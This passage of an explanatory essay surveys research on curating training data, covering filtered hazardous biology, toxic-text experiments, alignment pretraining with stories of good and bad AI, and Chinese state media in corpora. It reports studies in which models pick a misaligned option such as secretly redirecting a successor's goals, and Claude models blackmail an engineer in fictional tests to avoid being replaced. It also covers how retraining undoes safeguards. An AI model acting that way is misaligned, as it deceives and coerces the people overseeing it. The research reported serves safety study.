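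One weakness is that even the unfiltered model scored only 36 percent on the fill-in test, so the filter had only about 11 points of knowledge to remove. Other open models of roughly this size scored up to 50 percent. A more capable model might also derive more of the subject from the general biology that the filter left in.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), however, found that removing medical text from training data had more effect as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained without medical documents predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. Removing individual medical words and phrases from all documents instead reduced that fraction to less than one seven-thousandth. But 1.8 billion parameters is very small by current standards, and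 nobody has published the same comparison for a frontier model.

### Five years of reading

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. They retrained them on research papers about the removed subject for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. For a person, this would be:

305 million tokens × 0.75 words per token ≈ 229 million words

229 million words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 15,250 hours

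15,250 hours ÷ 8 hours a day ≈ 1,900 days, or a little over five years

The retraining went through the same papers twice, so a closer comparison is someone who reads for about two and a half years and then reads everything again. The filtered models resisted relearning the subject throughout. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models whose only safeguards came from post-training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid those other safeguards, didn't reduce the filtered models' ignorance at all. (An attempt to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training text failed.)

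Some of the filter's lasting effect may come from how slowly models learn through retraining, rather than from how completely the filter removed the subject. A person who had spent five years on the papers used for retraining would be an expert, but a language model retrained on the same text still struggled with exam questions.

The amounts of text make this plausible. The 0.94 percent of documents that the classifier considered more likely hazardous than not would total about 4.7 billion tokens if they were of average length, 15 times as much as the retraining used. The unfiltered model had trained on all of it, along with the ordinary biology around it, and had only reached 36 percent. O'Brien and colleagues write that the text used for retraining "is not a very large amount", and it was less than a thousandth of what the models had already been trained on. They think the harder part for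 anyone repeating it would be collecting good text, since the public dataset they used, together with its test questions, reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

The models may also have learned more than the exam measured. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that a model can learn a fact during training but fail to produce it when a request is worded differently. The models here trained on research papers, but the exam had them answer questions. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) and dispute that the models' slower relearning comes from the missing information at all.

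A fairer test of closure would compare how quickly a filtered model learns the excluded subject with how quickly an ordinary model learns another specialty it barely knows. If the speeds were the same, the filter would have left the model ignorant of the subject but not unusually slow to learn it.

### Making a subject harder to learn

A developer can also deliberately make a model hard to teach. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents most related to medicine from their corpus, up to 20 percent of its tokens. Then, after every 50 steps of normal pretraining, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make some of the removed documents less probable. They call this suppression.

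To measure the effect of filtering, they retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. The table gives the number of tokens this took.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
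| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The largest model needed more than 20 times as much retraining with suppression as with filtering alone, with almost no drop in performance on general text. The most interesting result is that this ratio grew with model size, although each row comes from a single pretraining run per method.

The absolute amounts are small, however. At the reading speed used above, 0.10 million tokens is about five hours of reading and 2.09 million is about 13 days. Every method Glarou and Jaggi tried eventually failed. Filtering therefore withstood the equivalent of five years of reading in one experiment and less than a day in another.

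Most of the difference probably comes from the tests. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and typical phrasing, which doesn't take long, whereas exam questions require particular facts. Consistent with this, when Glarou and Jaggi kept retraining the suppressed model well after it had caught up on medical papers, it still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. Their models were also much smaller than O'Brien and colleagues', so the retrained models had to catch up with an unfiltered model that had learned less. How durable a model's ignorance appears therefore depends heavily on what counts as having learned the subject.

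Human censors have nothing quite like suppression. They can ban a book or teach people to despise it, but they can't use the book to make people slower to learn its subject later.

### One page in the input

Filtered models could still answer questions on the removed subject when retrieval supplied the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write one question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on that subject. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for someone with the abstract. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer without the abstracts, but did well when given the right one, as the unfiltered model did.

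It may seem odd that one page can do what 229 million words of retraining could not. The reason is that the filter removed facts about one subject and left the ability to read. The filtered models had still learned from hundreds of billions of tokens how English works, how general biology works, and how to find the part of a passage that answers a question. With the abstract in the input, the model's answer depends on

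P(answer | abstract, question)

and the exact words it needs are right there at every step. After retraining, the abstract is gone and the answer depends on

P(answer | question)

When a model has seen an abstract only in training, everything the abstract contributed has to come from small changes to billions of weights, made while the model was predicting the abstract's wording rather than answering questions. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared finetuning models on information with putting the same information in their input, and found that models can often apply it more flexibly when it is in the input.

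The test was easy for retrieval because someone had already found the right page. Answering a question from an abstract is also much easier than planning a project in the field. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can search for the page can read it without a model's help.

Once the page leaves the input, the model is as ignorant as before, whereas foreign news had a lasting effect on the Beijing students' opinions. A model's curator therefore has to consider every conversation in which the page might appear, but not whether its content will carry over from one conversation to the next.

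This moves part of the control from whoever curates the corpus to whoever runs the search tool. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without text on a dangerous subject, then connect it to a database on that subject for trusted users only. The same arrangement would work for a politically sensitive subject, but not with open weights, since anyone can connect those to any source.

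### When removing bad text backfires

Two experiments on toxic and harmful text had found that deleting such text could make models behave worse. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. All the models then got the same post-training, including examples of refusing harmful requests, after which they all refused almost every harmful request. Differences appeared only after further training on school mathematics problems, which is known to weaken refusals even though it is unrelated to safety. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests.

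| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| With text scored 1 to 3 added back, rewritten to explain its dangers | 33.6 |
| With refusals of requests based on the worst text added as well | 25.1 |
| With moral lessons added as well | 20.0 |

One rewrite turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Maini and colleagues based the idea on how children are first protected from harmful material and later taught about it with guidance. They concluded that "Safety is not about censorship," having found that teaching a model about harmful material worked better than removing it from the training text.

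The evidence for the curriculum is stronger than the evidence that the ban backfired. The rise from 38.8 to 43.8 percent is small enough that it could partly be chance variation between training runs. Keeping only the safest text also changes the mix of subjects, which may have contributed to the rise. Still, removing everything harmful didn't produce a large improvement.

Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. They trained each version twice. A program then rated the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. The table compares the models trained with no 4chan text and those trained with 10 percent, on prompts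 about minority groups and other frequent targets of abuse.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10 percent 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means pushing the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model without treatment and less toxic after every treatment, although some of the differences were small. Steering works only if the model has a distinct internal pattern for toxicity, and Li and colleagues found that toxicity was easier to detect in the activity of the model trained on more toxic text. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting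 ordinary text, but weak steering of the 4chan model gave a lower toxicity score than strong steering of the clean model and harmed prediction less.

The benefit for steering peaked at around 10 percent. Li and colleagues don't recommend that figure to other developers, who would have to find their own.

### Precise knowledge and general habits

Filtering worked very well for O'Brien and colleagues but very badly in these two experiments. To explain the difference, they hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, which a model can get only from a small part of the corpus. They expect it to fail for what they call propensities, such as toxicity, willingness to go along with a harmful request, or following a set of principles, because a model can have these dispositions without knowing any particular fact.

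They tested part of this on Maini and colleagues' models. The model trained on filtered text was only slightly harder to retrain into compliance than the unfiltered one, and it complied considerably more often when given some kinds of prompt.

Filters can work much better against rare ideas than common ones, which helps explain the difference. The keyword list missed about 2 percent of relevant documents in its test. If a laboratory finding appears in 50 papers, that rate would let one through, which may be too few for the model to learn the finding. The same rate would let through 2 million of 100 million documents containing insults. The earlier worked example, in which a filter still let 10,000 documents through, also involved a common idea.

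A model can also develop a harmful disposition by combining things it learned from harmless text. People can be rude without having read 4chan, and any model that has learned to follow instructions has learned most of what it needs to follow a harmful one.

The hypothesis is still speculative, and O'Brien and colleagues formed it after seeing the results. It rests on comparisons between models of different sizes, trained on different text and tested at different stages. Li and colleagues' figures also suggest it's too simple. Before any treatment, their clean model was less toxic than the one whose training data included 4chan text, so leaving out toxic text did change a disposition in the intended direction. But it reduced the developer's ability to change that disposition further.

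Rathi and Radford tested whether a model must know a subject to refuse to discuss it. They trained their models to decline medical questions and answer other ones. The model trained without medical words and phrases refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and didn't start refusing ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents did much worse, refusing ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily recognize words it has rarely seen, whereas toxic writing mostly uses words it has often seen in other contexts. So Maini and colleagues' argument that models need exposure to bad material may hold for toxicity but not for a technical subject.

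For political control, the most important cases are probably those where a disposition depends on facts. The Beijing students trusted their government less after they read about events it had censored. Filters seem to be best at removing precise knowledge, such as every report of those events in a corpus, and removing it might also change the model's attitude to the government. None of these experiments tested that, but experiments that filter out text about AI to change how a model itself behaves come closer to testing it.

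| Measure | Models without hazardous biology |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Total in training; none over pages that retrieval supplies |
| Leakage | About 2 percent of relevant documents, in a test of the keyword list |
| Effect | Knowledge of the subject down to chance on the fill-in test; small or unwanted effects when other teams filtered toxic and harmful text |
| Durability | At least 305 million tokens of retraining when measured by exam questions; as little as 0.1 million in smaller models without medical text, when measured by predicting medical papers |
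| Resistance | None to the deletion itself; models trained only on clean text were harder to steer away from toxicity |

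## Models trained on stories of good and bad AI

Deleting a subject from the training text mostly changed what models knew about it. Training on text about AI tests more directly whether a curator can also set how a model behaves. Web text includes plenty of writing about AI, from safety research to novels in which machines turn on their makers. A chatbot has to predict what an AI assistant would do next, and it may draw on those descriptions. If so, training on many descriptions of scheming AIs could produce a scheming assistant, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI is misaligned when it acts against what its developers and users want, for instance by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

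### Four models

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained it on another 50 billion.

One model was trained on the ordinary text. For another, a word list removed about 9 percent of the pretraining documents. A name such as OpenAI or HAL 9000, the murderous film computer, was enough to remove a document, but "robot" counted only if a negative word such as "kills" also appeared. The remaining two models were trained on all the ordinary text plus extra documents, about 1 percent of their tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. Language models wrote these documents as news reports, research papers and lecture transcripts as well as fiction.

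The test consisted of two-option questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from publications on AI safety. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it pursue the model's own. For each of 2,671 questions, the team generated thousands of good and bad stories about similar situations. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching stories. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned option before any post-training.

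| Text about AI | Questions with matching stories (%) | Questions without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Bad stories added | 51 | 40 |
| Good stories added | 9 | 6 |

Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the ordinary model barely preferred the good option. It also had the strongest tendency of the four to choose an answer by its position. The researchers asked every question in both orders, which pulls such a model's score toward 50 percent. Part of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models may therefore come from this bias, but it can't explain scores as low as 9 and 6 percent.

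The good stories worked just as well on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't simply memorized answers. But both sets of questions had the same author, format and general subject. On a standard personality test, the good stories lowered the model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but made little difference to traits such as extraversion, and most of their effect disappeared after post-training. The stories seem to have changed how the model predicts an AI will act in a crisis more than they changed its general character.

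### Adding text and removing it

Filtering removed about 46 billion tokens and lowered the misaligned rate by 14 points. Adding about 5 billion tokens of good stories during pretraining, without removing any ordinary text, lowered it by 36 points. Doing both brought the rate down to 4 percent. After post-training, the rate was 7 percent with both and 9 percent with the good stories alone, so filtering added little once the stories were included.

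In this case, adding good stories had a much larger effect than filtering out bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because many of the good stories describe an AI that considers the harmful action and explains why it chooses the other one, whereas the filtered model had hardly encountered such situations. Filtering can remove bad examples, but it gives the model no specific guidance on how to behave instead. China's textbook reform also worked largely by adding material.

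The result complicates the earlier guess that a model adopts whichever view has the larger share of its text. The good stories amounted to only about a tenth of the volume that the filter flagged as AI text. But there were around 2,800 of them for each matching question, probably more than everything on the web about that exact situation, so share may still matter within a narrow topic.

Filtering changed a disposition here, though less than adding text did. This is also evidence against the hypothesis that filtering removes precise knowledge but can't change dispositions.

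The effect of the bad stories depends on when they are added. The table shows a weak effect, and none on the textbook questions. But adding the stories only during midtraining raised the rates to 67 percent on the matching questions and 60 percent on the others. Adding them in a short extra stage after midtraining raised the rates to 74 and 68 percent. So the experiment doesn't show that good examples inherently have a stronger effect than bad ones.

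### What post-training left

All the models then went through the same post-training, on about 2.15 million example conversations followed by roughly 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The next table gives the misaligned rate on the matching questions when the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. For comparison, the ordinary model scored 34 percent and the filtered model 28 percent.

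| Stories added | Throughout training (%) | In midtraining only (%) | In a short final stage only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9 | 14 | 9 |
| Bad | 21 | 42 | 43 |

The effect of the good stories clearly lasted through this post-training. The 21 percent is the strangest figure, because it means a model that had bad stories throughout its training ended up better than one that had none. Tice and colleagues point to the experiment with 4chan posts, in which toxic text made toxicity easier to train away. But the bad stories that came late in training did lasting harm, and nobody has a good explanation for why the timing reverses the effect. Each figure comes from a single training run, because a run cost about $35,000.

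Two kinds of further training tested whether the stories' effects would last. The models' rates hardly changed after another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice exercises. But training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips made all four models broadly misaligned, and the stories of good AI gave no consistent protection. One model trained on those stories recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

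A developer can also get a low score without any stories. OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size, scored 8 percent on the same test. The safety examples in Tice and colleagues' post-training mostly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than AIs that deceive or seek power. The stories may have made such a difference partly because post-training did little to address those behaviors.

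### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the result on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The researchers trained one copy of the pretrained model on 230,000 of the good stories, about 340 million tokens. A second copy got the same amount of bad stories, and a third got none. The researchers then trained all three to reason, using worked examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the stories' effect.

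On the two-option questions, training on good stories gave the best results and training on bad stories gave the worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than before, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

On tests less like the stories, the copies no longer ranked in the same order. The copies trained on good and bad stories scored about the same on five of seven tests of chat behavior. On the other two, the good-story copy did better in a scenario that gives the model a reason to blackmail someone, and the bad-story copy did better on questions that require concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy without stories on every chat test. In tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks that can't be passed honestly, the three copies had about the same average score.

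OpenAI suggests that text about good and bad AI conduct, however the story ends, might make the issue more prominent and so make good behavior easier to learn later. If so, the subject of the added text mattered more than its moral. Another possibility is that the stories made the models better at detecting when they were being tested.

The two experiments differ in ways that matter:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
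|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Stories | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or about 0.5 billion late | 0.34 billion, after pretraining |
| Later training | Examples and preferences, with some safety material | Examples and reinforcement learning, with no safety material |
| Tests | Two-option questions and personality tests | Two-option questions, chat and agent tasks |

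Late timing can't explain the weaker result by itself, since stories added late in training worked well in the smaller model. The stories' smaller share of the training text might explain it. OpenAI hasn't published how much text it used to pretrain the model, but if the amount matched that of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the stories would make up about 0.002 percent of the total, compared with at least about 0.1 percent in the other experiment. Reinforcement learning might also explain the difference, because the smaller models had none.

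OpenAI calls its results preliminary. They don't refute the earlier study, which didn't test chat or agent tasks, and both teams found the same pattern on the one test they shared. But curators care about how a model behaves, and there is now direct evidence that its answers to questions about stories can predict this poorly.

### Values from the first token

A different experiment suggests that starting early matters more for a model's general priorities than for specific behavior. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert short first-person comments into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. In each comment, the model judged the preceding text by a written set of principles. The comments averaged about 53 tokens and together added about half a percent to the corpus.

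One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and another only in the final stage. After identical post-training, the researchers ranked 16 values for each model by its choices in moral dilemmas. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the model trained on the comments from the start. Learning and creativity ranked highest for the model that got them late, as they did for a model trained on ordinary text and one trained on text with no harmful documents. Including the comments from the start also led to fewer risky choices than adding them late. The difference was about 4 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points at 3 billion, though the larger model was also trained on five times as much text.

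The late comments worked at least as well at helping models resist prompts designed to get around their refusals. That may help reconcile this study with the earlier one, in which late stories succeeded but closely resembled the test. The dilemmas in this study covered situations that the training had never targeted. Perhaps late text can teach a particular response, while changing a model's priorities takes more time and more varied contexts. That explanation would also fit OpenAI's results, though all of Minder and colleagues' models are tiny by current standards.

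Their result also depended on post-training. They wrote its example answers in the same voice as the comments, and the benefits shrank when they used ordinary answers instead. The model could learn a character from the early text, but it needed later training to adopt that character as the assistant.

### Documents that explain the principles

A canon usually comes with commentary, and Anthropic's researchers have tested what explanations add. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) started with a deliberately trivial case, training two copies of a small Llama model on different sets of documents about an AI's taste in cheese. In one set, the AI preferred cream cheese to Brie because cream cheese was affordable, and in the other, because the AI liked American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples, which expressed the cheese preferences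 without giving reasons.

The first copy's answers then favored affordable items in art, fashion and transport, while the second's took more pro-American positions on politics. The same training had given the two copies different values, depending on their earlier training. What children in Germany took from school also seems to have depended on what they heard at home.

The team then used the method on a serious problem. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful. The documents explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment.

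| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: harmful actions (%) | Qwen3-32B: harmful actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68 | 54 |
| Example conversations with reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Explanatory documents, then example conversations | 5 | 7 |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this result. But with many more examples, conversations with reasoning matched it on the Qwen3 model, so the documents may matter less to a developer who has many good examples.

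Explaining the rules also made them harder to abuse. When the documents for Qwen2.5 contained only rules, it misinterpreted its own policies to justify a harmful act in 20 percent of cases. More detailed rules reduced that to 12 percent, and explanations reduced it to 2 percent. Socrates' worry about the young man who can't say why something is honorable seems to apply to models too.

Anthropic uses related methods on its own models. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that hadn't covered such situations, which left the models to fall back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs. As evidence, it reports that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

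Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Fiction had done badly in an earlier experiment by Tice and colleagues, which included public-domain novels with a loyal AI companion added. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they describe how the AI reaches its decisions, but Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which features of the stories matter.

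The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that also rewarded harmlessness. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. It changed other parts of its safety training at the same time, so one can't tell from those models' better behavior how much the documents contributed.

### A few contrary examples

A small amount of conflicting material can override a large amount of midtraining. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about clerks who hire the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 assignments where both approaches gave the same answer.

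In the largest model, which has 110 billion parameters, 190 million tokens of documents determined which of the two approaches the model followed when they later conflicted. The charter-trained version followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the other version chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 percent) with ones that contradicted the documents. The charter-trained version now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In the opposite experiment, the other version's preference for the cheapest crew fell to 46 percent.

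In conversation, the charter-trained version still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who only interviewed it would have missed the change. This is very similar to what worried the researchers who studied textbooks in China, which was that students might recite official views without holding them.

The documents described an invented rulebook that nothing else in pretraining supported, and the 164 examples demonstrated the exact task tested. Values that run through a whole corpus might hold up better. Most of the results also come from one run per condition. Even so, the experiment shows how little text a later trainer may need. The students in Beijing changed their views of the government after about three hours of extra foreign news.

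The charter documents were also only partly effective for rules that the examples never demonstrated. Even when every example followed the charter, the largest model obeyed two such rules 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model without the documents.

### Reinforcement learning as a second upbringing

Reinforcement learning doesn't start from nothing. In an idealized version that Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, training increases reward but carries a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For two possible answers, A and B, the result is:

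P(A) / P(B) after = P(A) / P(B) before × exp(β × (reward for A − reward for B))

β sets how much the reward counts against staying close to the starting model. Suppose a model gives A nine times the probability of B. If both earn the same reward, the ratio stays at nine to one. To make them equally likely, β times the difference in reward has to reach about 2.2 in B's favor. So in theory the corpus keeps its influence wherever the rewards are indifferent, and loses it where they push hard the other way. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites research that found a similar tendency in practice, with reinforcement learning favoring solutions close to the original model.

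The rewards may themselves reflect a corpus. They often come from a reward model, a language model retrained to score answers according to people's preferences. Christian and colleagues asked ten leading reward models questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and recorded the score for every word in the vocabulary. One built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

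The difference was already present in the pretrained models. When the researchers trained reward models built on Gemma and Llama with identical data, the two became similar only after around 100,000 preference pairs or more. In another test, with models built on Qwen, the gap didn't close even with that much data.

These leanings seem unintended, and the study can't show which documents caused them, because Gemma and Llama differ in more than their training text. But it suggests that pretraining can influence a finished assistant twice, through the model being trained and through the model that scores its answers. A school reformer would have a similar problem if all the teachers had grown up on the old textbooks.

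Reinforcement learning often changes more than the formula implies, because all of a model's behavior depends on the same weights. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) extended teaching through documents to compassion for animals. Later, in *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model that had already trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about such compassion. They trained copies of the model further, on either general helpfulness or coding, and had another model score the copies' answers for compassion.

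| Further training | From examples (%) | From rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 36 | 15 |
| Coding | 65 | 30 |

Before this training, the model had scored 60 percent. Helpfulness examples eroded the value, but coding examples left it intact. The paper suggests that answering everyday questions uses the same parts of the model as moral judgment, while coding mostly doesn't. Training with rewards did more damage in both subjects, and even rewards for coding, which has nothing to do with animals, halved the score.

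These figures come from 30 questions and one model. The helpfulness examples were also poor, and the copy trained on them did worse on control questions too, so some of its decline may have little to do with compassion. The two reward-trained copies used different reward models. The broad contrast is plausible, but the numbers may not hold for other models.

Baines and colleagues found a similar weakness when they replaced their ambiguous examples with rewards for the same task. In a smaller model, the charter documents made a difference of 34 points after training on examples, but only 8 points after training on rewards. When the model could reason before answering, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

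Whether a value survives probably depends on which behavior is rewarded. The effect of Anthropic's documents lasted when harmless behavior was also rewarded, while most of the differences in OpenAI's models disappeared when the models were rewarded for solving problems. A curator who controls every stage of training can use the rewards to reinforce the canon. Someone who controls only the corpus can't, and is more like a parent whose child goes on to a school that teaches other ideas.

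| Measure | Models with curated text about AI |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Total in pretraining, but stories making up 1 percent of tokens were enough for a large effect |
| Leakage | Mattered little once good stories were present: the model that kept all ordinary text about AI did nearly as well as the filtered one |
| Effect | Misaligned answers down from 45 to 9 percent on questions; no consistent difference in a larger model's chat and agent behavior |
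| Durability | Good through ordinary post-training and harmless fine-tuning; poor against harmful fine-tuning or, in one case, 164 contrary examples; mixed under reinforcement learning |
| Resistance | Leanings from pretraining persisted in reward models through tens of thousands of preference pairs |

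## Chinese chatbots and state media in training data

In the language-model cases so far, the people choosing the training text were mostly researchers running experiments. China's government has political aims for that text and can make developers follow rules about it. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, the economist Tyler Cowen asked in the Marginal Revolution post *Will Chinese LLMs be much worse?* how such control could work. Someone censoring what people read can concentrate on the news and leave old books in the library, since hardly anyone opens them. But a language model learns from the old books as well as the news, and its answers are new text derived from all of it.

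Cowen supposed that a developer could keep all talk of Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed protests in 1989, out of the training data. It was less clear what else would have to be removed. Japanese accounts of the war with Japan, English-language economics blogs and discussions of John Stuart Mill on free speech might also be problems. Removing too much could make China's models much worse.

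### What the rules require

China issued its first rules for generative AI in July 2023. As Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), services must uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a safety assessment before release.

In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the details in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The document lists 31 risks, from subversion and separatism to gender discrimination and copyright infringement, and classifies most of them as "illegal and unhealthy information". The table shows the main checks.

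| Step | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Choosing a source | Reject it if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or unhealthy, and check again after collecting it |
| Filtering | Remove all such content with keywords, classifiers and human spot checks, and leave out information that the government has blocked |
| Checking by hand | At least 96 percent of a random sample of 4,000 or more items must be free of all 31 risks |
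| Checking with software | At least 98 percent of a random sample of 10 percent or more of the corpus must be free of them |
| Testing answers | At least 90 percent of answers to 1,000 or more test questions must be free of them |
| Testing refusals | The model must refuse at least 95 percent of forbidden questions and at most 5 percent of permitted ones |

The sampling checks leave a lot of room. In a pool the size of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents, a 2 percent failure rate would allow 194 million unacceptable ones. The checks are also bad at finding rare ideas. In the worked example near the start, the filter left an unwanted idea in one of every 100,000 items. The probability that a sample of 4,000 contains even one of those items is

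1 − (1 − 0.00001)^4,000 ≈ 0.04

The idea would be absent from 96 percent of samples, and a sample that contained it would still pass. The filtering rule requires developers to remove all such content, but the sampling can't establish whether they have.

The refusal test also gives developers a reason to keep political knowledge in the corpus. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". A developer who deleted every document on these subjects would struggle to produce a model that could answer the questions.

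China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards body (SAC) then issued a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect that November. According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, it largely repeats the earlier document but has a higher status. It keeps the 5 percent limit on each source and requires developers to filter all training data. It also suggests fine-tuning models on examples that people have labeled for safety. According to CSET's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*, a draft of the companion standard on labeling counted censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety.

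Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek all helped draft the national standard, so they know what it requires. It is less clear how closely they follow it. According to the introduction to the English translation, it is doubtful that the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly. There has been some enforcement involving training data. Pan and Xu quote the internet regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, which said that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources.

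### State text in foreign models

These rules apply to services offered in China, but text from the Chinese state also reaches models that American companies train. The main evidence comes from six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026).

The researchers started with two collections of text that the Chinese state had written or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader. They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if the overlap in their five-word sequences was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the documents are equally long and neither repeats a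 sequence, this means they share a fifth of their sequences.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that named political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the name. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the average rate.

The 1.64 percent of documents that matched is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who blocked those sites would therefore keep most of the state's wording, because other people had copied it across the web.

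State media also tends to be free to read, while many independent publishers charge for access or, like the *New York Times*, sue AI companies for using their articles. A state can also delete its critics' text. Suppose that 20 documents praise a policy and 20 criticize it. If the state adds 40 documents that praise it, the favorable share rises from 50 to 75 percent. If the state also deletes 15 of the critical documents, the share rises to 92 percent. A foreign developer who collects the remaining text gets this skew without having chosen it.

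Companies don't publish the training data for their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested those models for memorized text. They picked 20-word phrases typical of the state collections and gave each model the first ten words. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, so they had probably seen this material in training.

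### Which results are causal

One of the six studies changed the training text and measured the result. Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original corpus. They pretrained copies of it further, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web documents. All the copies then got the same post-training in English. Another model compared each copy's answers to 144 Chinese prompts about China with those of a copy that had no extra Chinese text, and chose the answer to each prompt that was more favorable to the government.

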